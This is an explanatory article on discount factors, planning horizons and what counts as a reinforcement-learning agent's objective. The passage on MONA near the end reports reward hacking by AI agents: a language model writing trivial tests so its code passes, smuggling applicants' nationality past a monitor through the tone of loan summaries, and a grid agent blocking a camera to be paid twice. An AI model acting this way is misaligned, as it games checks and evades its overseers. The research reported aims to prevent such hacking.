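# Changes in discount factor and planning horizon as changes of an agent's objective

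## Rewards, discounting and what an agent's objective is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent chooses a series of actions and receives a number, called the reward, at each step. The discount factor sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead beyond which the agent ignores rewards. Economists use both ideas to describe how people trade present against future consumption. Two agents with identical rewards can act differently because one gives more weight to later rewards. Whether they have different objectives, or the same objective with different patience, depends on how one defines an objective.

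### The decision process

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each move. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Some textbooks, including *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018), count the discount factor as a fifth component.

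A policy is a rule that gives either an action or a probability distribution over actions for every situation the agent might face. The return is the weighted sum of all rewards from a given step on. Because the return usually depends partly on chance, agents compare policies by their expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The policy ordering ranks all policies by expected return.

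### Weighting rewards by delay

The weights in the return come from a discount function, d(t), where t counts steps from the present. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, then

Return = d(0)r₀ + d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + …

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, allow the discount function d to be any function with values between 0 and 1 and d(0) = 1. They single out the exponential form, the hyperbolic form and the cut-off form, which they call "bounded planning".

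| Discount function | Formula | Example | Weight at step 0 | at step 1 | at step 2 | at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | d(t) = γ^t | γ = 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Hyperbolic | d(t) = 1/(1 + kt) | k = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Cut-off | d(t) = 1 if t ≤ n, otherwise 0 | n = 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under exponential discounting, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same constant, the discount factor γ (gamma). At γ = 0 the agent values only the immediate reward, and at γ = 1 it values all rewards equally. Hyperbolic weights fall fast at first and slowly later. With k = 1, a reward loses half its weight when it is delayed from now to the next step, but only an eighth of its remaining weight when it is delayed from step 6 to step 7. Cut-off weights are equal for all rewards within the planning horizon and zero beyond it.

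Only the ratios between weights matter for choice. As Lattimore and Hutter point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ordering of policies. The sum of the weights matters because it affects whether the return is finite. Exponential weights with γ below 1 add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the return is finite even if the process never ends, provided the rewards are bounded. Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so the return can be infinite. To deal with this, Skalse and Abate mostly assume that every run of the process ends, while Lattimore and Hutter either restrict the environments or raise the denominator of the weights to a power slightly above 1.

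A cut-off can be either a constant horizon or a fixed lifetime. An agent with a constant horizon always looks the same number of steps ahead. A fixed lifetime ends at a particular date, which gets closer as the agent ages. Lattimore and Hutter treat the two separately because an agent with a fixed lifetime keeps to its plans, while one with a constant horizon may not.

Economists used such weighted sums before computer scientists did. The discounted-utility model goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1937 article "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write its weights as (1/(1 + ρ))^t, where ρ is the discount rate. This is exponential discounting with γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to a rate of 25 per cent per step. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximises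 such a sum.

Exponential weights shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that uses them has an effective horizon rather than a strict planning horizon. The effective horizon is the number of steps ahead that carry most of the weight. The common rule of thumb for it is 1/(1 − γ), which gives 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 4 for γ = 0.75 and 5 for γ = 0.8. At γ = 0.8, the first five steps hold 67 per cent of the total weight. As γ approaches 1, the share within the effective horizon approaches about 63 per cent.

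Other definitions of the effective horizon give different numbers. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines it as the point where half the weight still lies ahead. For γ = 0.95 that is about 14 steps, compared with 20 by the rule of thumb, and he concludes that such an agent will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses a definition in which the share of the weight to neglect can be chosen. Neglecting only 1 per cent gives the same agent a horizon of 90 steps. A stated effective horizon therefore means little without its definition.

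### The three-offer example

Suppose an agent at step 0 can either take a reward of 11, which ends the process, or wait. If it waits, at step 2 it can either take a reward of 30, which also ends the process, or wait again for a reward of 80 at step 6. All other rewards are zero. The process is deterministic, so the return of each plan is a single reward multiplied by its weight.

| Discount factor | Take 11 now | Take 30 at step 2 | Take 80 at step 6 | Choice |
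|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 30 × 0.5² = 7.5 | 80 × 0.5⁶ = 1.25 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 30 × 0.75² ≈ 16.88 | 80 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 14.24 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 30 × 0.8² = 19.2 | 80 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 20.97 | 80 |

The small change from 0.75 to 0.8 makes the agent go past the 30 and continue for four more steps, although at 0.8 the plan to wait for 80 wins by less than two points. Between these discount factors there are exact switching points, at which the agent is indifferent between two offers.

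Agents with cut-off weights also make one of three choices, depending on their planning horizon. An agent that looks at most one step ahead takes 11, one that looks two to five steps ahead takes 30, and one that looks six or more steps ahead waits for 80. The agent with γ = 0.8 has an effective horizon of 5 steps but still chooses the reward at step 6, because an effective horizon is not a cut-off. An agent with a planning horizon of 5 steps gives that reward no weight and takes 30.

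A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 values the offers at 11, 10 and about 11.43. It ranks 80 first, 11 second and 30 last, and no exponential agent shares that ranking: any discount factor low enough to put 11 above 30 also puts 11 above 80. (Whether the hyperbolic agent would still pass up the 30 once it reached step 2 is another matter.)

A higher discount factor does not always lead an agent to choose a later reward. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small counterexample in which the agent picks one of two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.2 the right branch is worth only 8, because the agent heavily discounts the delayed gain, so it goes left. At γ = 0.5 the right branch is worth 12.5 and the agent goes right. At γ = 0.8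 it is worth 8 again, because the discounted loss offsets most of the discounted gain, and the agent goes left.

In the three-offer example, the three agents in the table all had the same reward function. Each received the same offers at the same steps, and each would get a reward of 30 for taking the offer of 30. But an observer would see one agent pursue the 11, another the 30 and another the 80. Did they have different objectives?

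### Three meanings of "objective"

An agent's "objective" can mean the reward function alone, the reward function together with the discounting, or the ordering of policies that the two produce in a given environment. Researchers use the term in all three senses, sometimes within a single work.

In the narrowest usage, "objective" means the reward function, so the three agents have the same objective. Much work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, takes this view. Skalse and Abate describe the standard arrangement, in which the reward function represents the agent's preferences and a separate "behavioural model" describes how the agent gets from those preferences to a policy. They place the discount function in the behavioural model, which makes patience part of how the agent pursues what it wants. In his survey *Reinforcement Learning*,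 Murphy (2024) first states the agent's goal as maximising the undiscounted sum of expected rewards and introduces the discount factor only later, when he defines the return.

Engineers also often treat the discount factor as a setting rather than as part of the task. Samiei and colleagues placed 40 rewards of one point each in two clusters on a grid and trained agents with ten different discount factors. They scored all the agents mainly by the reward collected in an episode. The best discount factor was 0.938 (an effective horizon of about 16 steps) when the clusters were tight, and 0.969 (about 32 steps) when the rewards lay further apart. Every agent on a given grid had the same task, to collect the points, and its discount factor helped or hindered it in doing so.

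Economics has an older version of the idea. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that for Samuelson, a change in a person's preference for the present changes only the discount rate, not the utility function. She contrasts this with the modern view, in which a family of utility functions, each with its own discount rate, can represent the same preferences over time. If the modern view is right, a utility function alone does not identify a person's preferences, and by analogy a reward function alone does not identify an agent's.

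The wider usage makes discounting part of the objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) divides a decision process into an environment, made up of the states, actions, transition probabilities and starting state, and an "objective specification", made up of the reward function and discount factor. By this definition, the agents with γ = 0.75 and γ = 0.8 have different objective specifications, and would even if they made the same choices.

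*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) offers an argument for the wider usage. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal, and does not mention discounting. Bowling and colleagues start instead from preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. They prove that preferences satisfying five axioms correspond to a reward function and a discount function, and determine both except for the scale of the reward function.

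Four of the axioms are the standard ones of expected-utility theory, and the fifth concerns delay. When one history is preferred to another, adding the same step to the start of both must shrink the strength of the preference by a factor, which is the discount for that step. The discount may vary from one kind of step to another, and a constant γ is a special case. On this account, an agent's patience is part of its preferences. But the argument depends on counting preferences about timing among the agent's goals from the outset. A defender of the narrow usage, who regards timing as a matter of method, need not grant this, so the theorem alone cannot persuade them.

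In the remaining usage, only the ranking of policies matters. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define three notions of a task without using rewards: a set of acceptable behaviours, an ordering over behaviours, and an ordering over trajectories (the paths an agent can take through the process). They then ask which tasks a reward function can express. Subramani and colleagues likewise compare their objective specifications by the policy orderings they induce. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, also treat a task chiefly as a policy ordering, and mention the set of optimal policies as an alternative.

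Subramani and colleagues argue that the ranking of all policies matters because training often fails to find the best one, so the ranking further down affects what the agent ends up doing. In the three-offer example, the offers are worth 11, 14.7 and about 9.4 to an agent with γ = 0.7, so it takes the 30, as does an agent with γ = 0.75. But the first agent's second choice is the 11 and the other's is the 80, so they would choose differently if the 30 disappeared.

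Two agents with different discount factors can rank the same offers identically and still disagree about policies that involve chance. Agents with γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9 both rank 80 above 30 and 30 above 11. Suppose they can also toss a coin at the start, taking the 11 on heads and waiting for the 80 on tails. At γ = 0.8, this gamble is worth about 16 and the 30 is worth 19.2, so the agent prefers the 30. At γ = 0.9, the gamble is worth about 26.8 and the 30 is worth 24.3, so the agent prefers the gamble.

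Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour. If the goal already ranks every policy, they say, the agent's intelligence has little use beyond carrying out the top-ranked one. They define goals without reference to the environment, and the agent has to work out what its goal requires in the environment it is in.

A policy ordering, by contrast, is always defined for a particular environment, so the usages can disagree in either direction. If all three offers fell due at step 2, changing γ from 0.75 to 0.8 would multiply each one's value by the same factor. The ordering of policies, including gambles, would stay the same even though the pair of reward function and discount factor had changed. If a designer instead kept the original dates and doubled every offer, to 22, 60 and 160, the reward function would be different, but the agent would rank its policies as before at every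 discount factor.

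## Establish what the discount factor stands for

Suppose the discount factor in the three-offer example falls from 0.8 to 0.75, so that the agent takes the 30 instead of waiting for the 80. Whether its objective has changed depends on what the discount factor stands for. It may express time preference, meaning that the agent cares less about a reward because it comes later. It may express a belief that the process could end before the reward arrives. Or an engineer may have chosen it to make training work, while judging the agent by some other measure. The formula for the return is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from the formula which one applies.

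### Time preference

Economists encountered this ambiguity long ago. In their 2002 review, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and "time preference" only for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. Someone may choose $100 today over $110 next year because they doubt that the payer will keep the promise, expect prices to rise, or expect to be richer next year and get less out of each extra dollar. None of these reasons requires caring less about next year itself. A discount rate calculated from the choice combines all the reasons behind it, so a researcher who treats it as pure time preference can overstate how impatient people are.

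An agent with pure time preference and a discount factor of 0.75 values a reward of 80 that is certain to arrive at step 6 at only about 14.24. If its factor has fallen from 0.8 to 0.75, each step of delay now removes a quarter of a reward's value instead of a fifth. Neither the low valuation nor the change is a mistake that better information could correct. It is most natural to speak of a changed objective in this case, the one that fits the axioms of Bowling and colleagues, which place discounting within preferences.

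### A belief that the process may end

Now suppose that the agent's time preference is 0.9 per step, and that at each step the process survives to the next one with probability p. Once the process ends, it pays nothing more. A reward r due at step t arrives only if the process survives t times in a row, which has probability p^t. The expected value of the reward, after discounting, is

0.9^t × p^t × r = (0.9p)^t × r

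The agent therefore makes the same choices as one with a discount factor of 0.9p in a process that is sure to last. In the three-offer example, a modest fall in p is enough to change the choice:

| Survival chance per step | Resulting factor | Chance of reaching step 2 | Chance of reaching step 6 | Value of the 30 | Value of the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.889 (8/9) | 0.8 | 79% | 49% | 19.2 | 20.97 |
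| 0.833 (5/6) | 0.75 | 69% | 33% | 16.88 | 14.24 |

The agent in the lower row gives up on the 80 because it now has only a one-in-three chance of living to collect it. Its beliefs about its survival have changed, but it still values the rewards as before and discounts delay itself at 0.9.

The equivalence holds only if the risk of ending is the same everywhere and outside the agent's control, and the ending itself is worth zero. If waiting were riskier than other actions, a single discount factor could not describe the agent's choices. If the ending carried a penalty, discounting the original rewards would not account for it.

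The two kinds of agent choose differently when they can affect survival. Suppose the agent with p = 5/6 could give up 5 at the outset to guarantee that the process lasts. Its factor would then be 0.9 and the 80 would be worth about 42.5, so it would readily accept. An agent whose 0.75 is pure time preference would gain nothing from the guarantee.

A lower factor can also stand for a belief that the world changes slowly. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) prove that an agent with a given factor ranks policies exactly as a more patient agent does in a world that sometimes stays in the same state for a step. In the three-offer example, an agent might have a factor of 0.8 and believe that each step of waiting has a one-in-four chance of bringing it no closer to a reward. Each step of progress then multiplies a reward's value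 by (0.75 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.75. This agent, too, takes the 30, though its patience hasn't changed and it expects to survive.

Uncertainty about the risk can even produce hyperbolic weights. The biologist Peter Sozou showed this in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998). The hazard rate, λ, is the rate at which the process tends to end. If the agent knows λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting. If it doesn't know λ and gives the possible values an exponential distribution with mean k, it has to average over them:

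Average of e^(−λt) over λ = 1/(1 + kt)

With k = 1, these are the hyperbolic weights from the earlier table, under which the agent plans to wait for the 80. The weights fall fast at first because the process may be very dangerous, and slowly later because a process that has survived long is probably safe. By step 2, the agent's average estimate of the hazard rate has dropped from 1 to 1/3, so it keeps to its plan of waiting, unlike an agent that applies the original weights afresh at every date. Sozou's agent has no time preference, even though hyperbolic weights are often taken as a sign of impatience.

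### A setting used in training

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two discount factors that many descriptions conflate. The evaluation factor is part of the problem and defines how good a policy is. The guidance factor is a parameter of the planning algorithm, and the engineer may set it to whatever value produces the best policy as measured with the evaluation factor.

The objective used to train an agent often differs from the one used to judge it. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that in most applications, people judge an agent by its total undiscounted reward. In a popular set of simulated robot tasks, engineers usually train with a factor of 0.99, which has an effective horizon of 100 steps, and then score the robot over 1,000 steps. A factor of 0.999 would match the scoring better, but it rarely works well, possibly because the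 estimates of future reward become too noisy.

Common training code also departs from the discounted return in another way. The policy-gradient method adjusts a policy directly towards actions with higher estimated value. The exact formula for the discounted return makes these adjustments smaller for actions taken late in a run, but most software leaves out this reduction, as Tang and colleagues note. A robot "trained at 0.99" may therefore have a policy that maximises neither the discounted return from the start nor the undiscounted score, so it would be wrong to describe its objective as "reward discounted at 0.99".

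### Is discounting a proper objective for a task that never ends?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting doesn't define an objective for a large class of tasks. These are continuing tasks, in which the agent's experience isn't divided into episodes, such as managing a warehouse's stock or controlling the temperature of a data centre.

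An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate a single number. Discounting gives each policy one number per state, the return it can expect from there. By the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can store a separate action for every state. In a large world it can't, so it must use function approximation, computing its actions from a limited set of parameters such as the weights of a neural network. It can then represent only some policies. Usually, which of these does best depends on the starting state, so none is optimal by this definition.

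A small example shows the difficulty. An agent cannot tell states A and B apart, so it has to take the same action in both. It starts in A, where going left pays 10 and going right pays nothing. Either way it moves to B and stays there for good. In B, going left pays nothing and going right pays 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.8, its two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Return from A | Return from B | Long-run average reward per step |
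|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Choosing between them requires deciding how much each state counts. If only the starting state counts, left is better. Naik and colleagues reject counting only the starting state because it gives "undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime", and because the agent may never see that state again.

If each state is weighted by the share of time the agent spends there, right ranks first whatever the discount factor. An agent whose state already follows its long-run distribution will follow the same distribution at every later step. Its expected reward is therefore the same average, r̄, at every step, and its expected discounted return is r̄/(1 − γ). Changing γ multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Letting γ approach 1 also leads to average reward. Naik and colleagues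 therefore recommend maximising average reward directly, and list several algorithms that do so.

Their mathematics is sound, but their rejection of the starting state is weak. The return from the starting state (or its average, if the start is random) is a single number for each policy, so it ranks all policies. In the example, left has the higher return for any factor below 10/11, and right for any factor above. Naik and colleagues object that this puts too much weight on early life, but an agent with a real time preference does put more weight on early life, so for such an agent the objection is circular. The claim in their title is true of the usual state-by-state definition but not of every way of discounting.

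The complaint has more force when nobody has a reason to favour early rewards. The owner of a data centre would not want a gain of 10 on the first day and nothing afterwards. One step later, when it is stuck in B, even the discounting agent would do better with the other policy. So the argument is a good reason not to measure success by discounted return in a continuing task, but it doesn't apply to agents that really are impatient or may not survive.

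Maximising average reward is itself an extreme position on timing, because a one-time gain doesn't change the long-run average. Even if going left in A gave a one-time reward of ten million, an agent maximising average reward would still go right. Average reward is also useful for comparing plans only when the task continues indefinitely. The three-offer example ends, so every plan in it has a long-run average of zero.

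If the three-offer process restarted one step after each ending, the agent could take 11 at every step, 30 every three steps or 80 every seven steps. Its average reward per step would be 11, 10 or about 11.43, respectively. The hyperbolic agent with k = 1 assigned the same values to these offers. An observer who saw only the agent's ranking of the offers could not tell whether it was discounting hyperbolically, unsure of its hazard rate or maximising its average reward over many rounds.

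Naik and colleagues warn against concluding that γ is harmless, because with standard algorithms such as Q-learning the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved". These algorithms estimate the discounted value of each action and pick the best one in the current state, which is not the same as maximising the average. In their example, an agent at a fork can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2 after five steps. It learns to go left with a low discount factor and right with a high one.

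A high enough discount factor would fix this. In any finite process, there is a critical value above which the best policy stays the same and also maximises average reward. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. But the critical value depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know in advance, and many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

### Why a lower factor can help a learner

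An engineer who cares about the long run might still train with a lower discount factor to save computation. Another reason, identified by Jiang and colleagues, is that an agent with little data can get a better policy, even by the long-run measure, if it plans less far ahead.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision processes, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and fixed the evaluation factor, which they used to score policies, at 0.99. The agent estimated the rewards and transition probabilities from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of random behaviour, each 10 steps long. It then computed the best policy for its estimated model, using guidance factors from 0 to 0.99. They repeated this with 1,000 data sets for each process and amount of data. The guidance factor that gave the best results rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below the evaluation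 factor.

They explain the result as overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents of its data for real patterns. At a factor of 0, only immediate rewards matter, so barring ties only one policy can be optimal, whatever the agent believes about transitions. As the factor rises, more policies become optimal under some possible set of transitions, so a bad model can mislead a patient planner in more ways. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Their bound on the loss has two terms. The first is for short-sightedness and vanishes as the guidance factor approaches the evaluation factor. The second is for errors in the model, and it grows with the guidance factor and shrinks as data accumulate.

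Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with a strict planning horizon, a limit on how many steps ahead a search algorithm could look. They tested it on a benchmark in which a simulated rover searches for valuable rocks. An intermediate limit always worked best, and the best limit increased as the algorithm sampled more possible futures (5,000, 20,000 and then 100,000).

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a different kind of learner and found out exactly what the lower factor does to it. In temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate V of the return from each state. After receiving a reward r and moving to a new state with estimate V′, it adjusts V in proportion to the error r + γV′ − V. Write γₑ for the evaluation factor and γ for the lower factor used in training. The error can be rearranged as

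r + γV′ − V = (γ/γₑ) × [ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV′ − V − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V ]

The bracketed expression is the error of a learner that uses the higher factor γₑ, with its rewards scaled up and an extra term that pulls V towards zero. A penalty on the square of V would produce the same term. Training at 0.8 when the evaluation factor is 0.99 is therefore the same as training at 0.99 with rewards about 24 per cent larger, a slightly smaller learning rate and a penalty of about 0.12 times V². Statisticians call such a penalty a regulariser and routinely use it to keep estimates from fitting noise. On this account, the lower factor makes the learner's estimates more conservative and need not mean that anyone cares less about the future.

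In tests on 1,000 random 4 × 4 grids, Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount factor improved the estimates most when data were scarce. It also helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the process was slow to move between regions of the grid. An ordinary penalty on the learner's parameters worked about as well as lowering the factor. They then trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and scored them by undiscounted reward. With the full 200,000 steps, factors around 0.99 worked best. With fewer steps, lower factors generally did better, though the effect varied a good deal between tasks.

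Poor perception can have a similar effect to scarce data. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest factor did best. With moderate noise, a lower factor could beat it, and with heavy noise the agents failed at every factor. In their random processes, an agent that could not tell any of the states apart lost nothing by using a factor of 0.

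In all these experiments, the researchers' objective stayed the same, and they would have raised the discount factor again with more data or better sensors. Jiang and colleagues used a factor of 0.5 in their experiment but scored the agent at 0.99, so an observer who took 0.5 for the goal would misjudge the agent. But changing the discount factor can still change what the agent learns to do, even when the designers' objective stays the same.

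### Discounting that shortens a language model's reasoning

Language models that solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning often write more than they need. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, shortened the reasoning by discounting. A token is a short piece of text, and producing one counts as one step. If the model writes K tokens of reasoning, its return is

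Return = γ^K × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + reward for correct formatting

At a factor of 0.999, for example, a correct answer would be worth about 0.90 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 0.82 after 200.

With γ close to 1, this favours accuracy first and brevity second. If a policy succeeds with probability p and takes L steps on average when it does, its discounted value is approximately

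p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the term with L becomes negligible unless two policies have the same p. Further from 1, a policy with a lower p can be worth more if it succeeds sooner. For example, a policy that always succeeds on its third step is worth γ², while one that succeeds nine times out of ten on its second step is worth 0.9γ. The faster, less reliable policy is worth more when γ is below 0.9.

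Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with and without discounting and tested them on several sets of mathematics problems. These are some of the results:

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discounting | with | Mean length in tokens without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
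| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

Accuracy hardly changed on most tests, while answers became 13 to 43 per cent shorter across all results. The gain on AIME was measured on only 30 problems. Accuracy also held steady partly because Ayoub and colleagues reported the discount factor that gave the shortest answers among those that did not lower accuracy on the training problems. When they varied the factor for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounting always shortened the answers but could make them less accurate.

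They discounted only the reasoning because, when they discounted the whole response, the model sometimes left out formatting tags that the automatic checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent.

The discount factor here is partly a training setting and partly an element of the objective. Ayoub and colleagues picked γ by trial and judged the models by accuracy and length, never by discounted return. But they did want shorter answers, because every token takes time and money, and they used the discount to train for that. (They note that in this kind of task a small penalty per token amounts to the same thing, which raises the question of when a discount can be rewritten as a reward.) Once trained, the model computes no discounted sum. It tends to reason briefly, but we can't tell from this alone whether it would prefer a small reward today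 to a larger one tomorrow.

### Training with a discount factor of zero

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the shortest possible horizon in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They train an agent to maximise only the reward for its next action, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. To keep the agent useful, they add a second reward, the approval of an overseer who predicts how much the action will help later, without seeing the outcome.

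The aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action setting up a later reward. An agent that learns only from the reward for its current action has no incentive to prepare such a hack, unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and for code that passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better. Farquhar and colleagues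 had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment differs somewhat from normal use.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and then decided accordingly. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

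A third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent on a small grid was meant to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would detect the block and end the run. The agent could collect the reward twice by parking a block in front of the camera and then pushing both blocks in. Agents with short optimisation horizons behaved as intended if the overseer's predictions were good, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the predictions, an agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but it still did the task without cheating over a range of horizons.

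An agent trained with a discount factor of 0 can still behave far-sightedly. Suppose an overseer in the three-offer example scores each action by its discounted value at a factor of 0.8. At step 0, the agent compares 11 for taking the offer with about 20.97 for waiting, and waits. At step 2, it compares 30 with 80 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 32.77, and waits again. It ends up with the 80, as would an agent whose own factor is 0.8. Farquhar and colleagues prove the general result that, with ideal approval, one-step optimisation finds a policy that is optimal over the long run. Inferring the agent's patience from its discount factor would therefore give the wrong answer, because the reward already accounts for future payoffs.

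The protection depends on the overseer judging by prediction alone. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on what a fixed copy of the model actually decided, the smuggling returned. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems. It doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent either, because a model that has picked up long-term aims elsewhere in its training may pursue them even though the one-step reward doesn't encourage this.

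### Questions to ask

The measure used to judge an agent helps show what its discount factor stands for. If the designers score the agent by undiscounted reward, average reward or accuracy, and would raise the factor if they had more data, then the factor is a training setting. The designers' notes are often the best evidence, since a trained network may contain no discount factor to inspect. Changing a training setting can still produce a different policy, so classifying the factor this way doesn't show that the agent is unchanged.

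Telling the agent that the process is certain to last until step 6 can show what its discount factor of 0.75 stands for. If the 0.75 combines a time preference of 0.9 with a survival chance of 5/6, the agent will now wait for the 80. If it is pure time preference, the agent will still take the 30. This test works only for an agent that can take in the news and act on it. A network trained at a fixed factor may make the same choice despite the news, whatever the factor originally stood for.

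*Would the agent give anything up to make the process last longer or run faster?* An agent that discounts because it expects an early end has a reason to make sacrifices for safety, and one that expects delays has a reason to make sacrifices for speed. A merely impatient agent will also make sacrifices for speed, so only an offer of safety distinguishes it from one that expects an early end.

Under MONA, the reward reflects some future consequences, so we cannot tell from the discount factor alone how far ahead the agent's behaviour reaches.

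Different parts of the same discount factor may stand for different things. A factor of 0.75 can be the product of a factor for impatience and a probability of survival, and an engineer may have lowered it further because data were limited. If the entire drop from 0.8 to 0.75 comes from a lower estimate of survival, the agent's objective has not changed, and anyone who thinks it is wrong to take the 30 has reason to check that estimate.

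## Work out whether the best policy changes, and at what cost

Whatever the discount factor stands for, changing it does not always change what the agent does. In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, we can calculate exactly which changes affect the agent's behavior. We can also calculate how much the agent would lose, judged by the old discount factor, if it followed the new policy.

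### Where the best policy switches

People often don't know the right discount factor precisely, so Smallwood (1966), in *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*, examined how the best policy depends on it. He found that the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with one policy that is optimal throughout. The policies of neighbouring intervals choose different actions in only one state, and they are equally good at the boundary.

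The three-offer example has two decisions, one at step 0 and one at step 2. At step 0, taking the 11 is as good as waiting for the 30 when 11 = 30γ², which gives γ = √(11/30) ≈ 0.606. At step 2, the 80 is four steps away, so taking the 30 is as good as waiting when 30 = 80γ⁴, which gives γ = (3/8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.783.

| Discount factor | Decision at step 0 | Decision at step 2 | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|---|
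| Below 0.606 | Take | Take | 11 |
| 0.606 to 0.783 | Wait | Take | 30 |
| Above 0.783 | Wait | Wait | 80 |

Only one decision changes at each boundary. An agent with a discount factor below 0.606 never reaches step 2, but its policy still includes an action for that step. Raising the discount factor from 0.65 to 0.75 doesn't change the best policy, while the smaller increase from 0.75 to 0.8 makes the agent give up the 30 and wait for the 80.

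*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that the number of switching points is finite. The expected return of a fixed policy is one polynomial in γ divided by another, and so is the difference between the returns of two policies. Unless this difference is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many discount factors. It also varies continuously, so one policy can overtake another only at a discount factor where their returns are equal. A finite process has finitely many pairs of policies to compare, so this can happen at only finitely many discount factors.

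### How to find the boundaries

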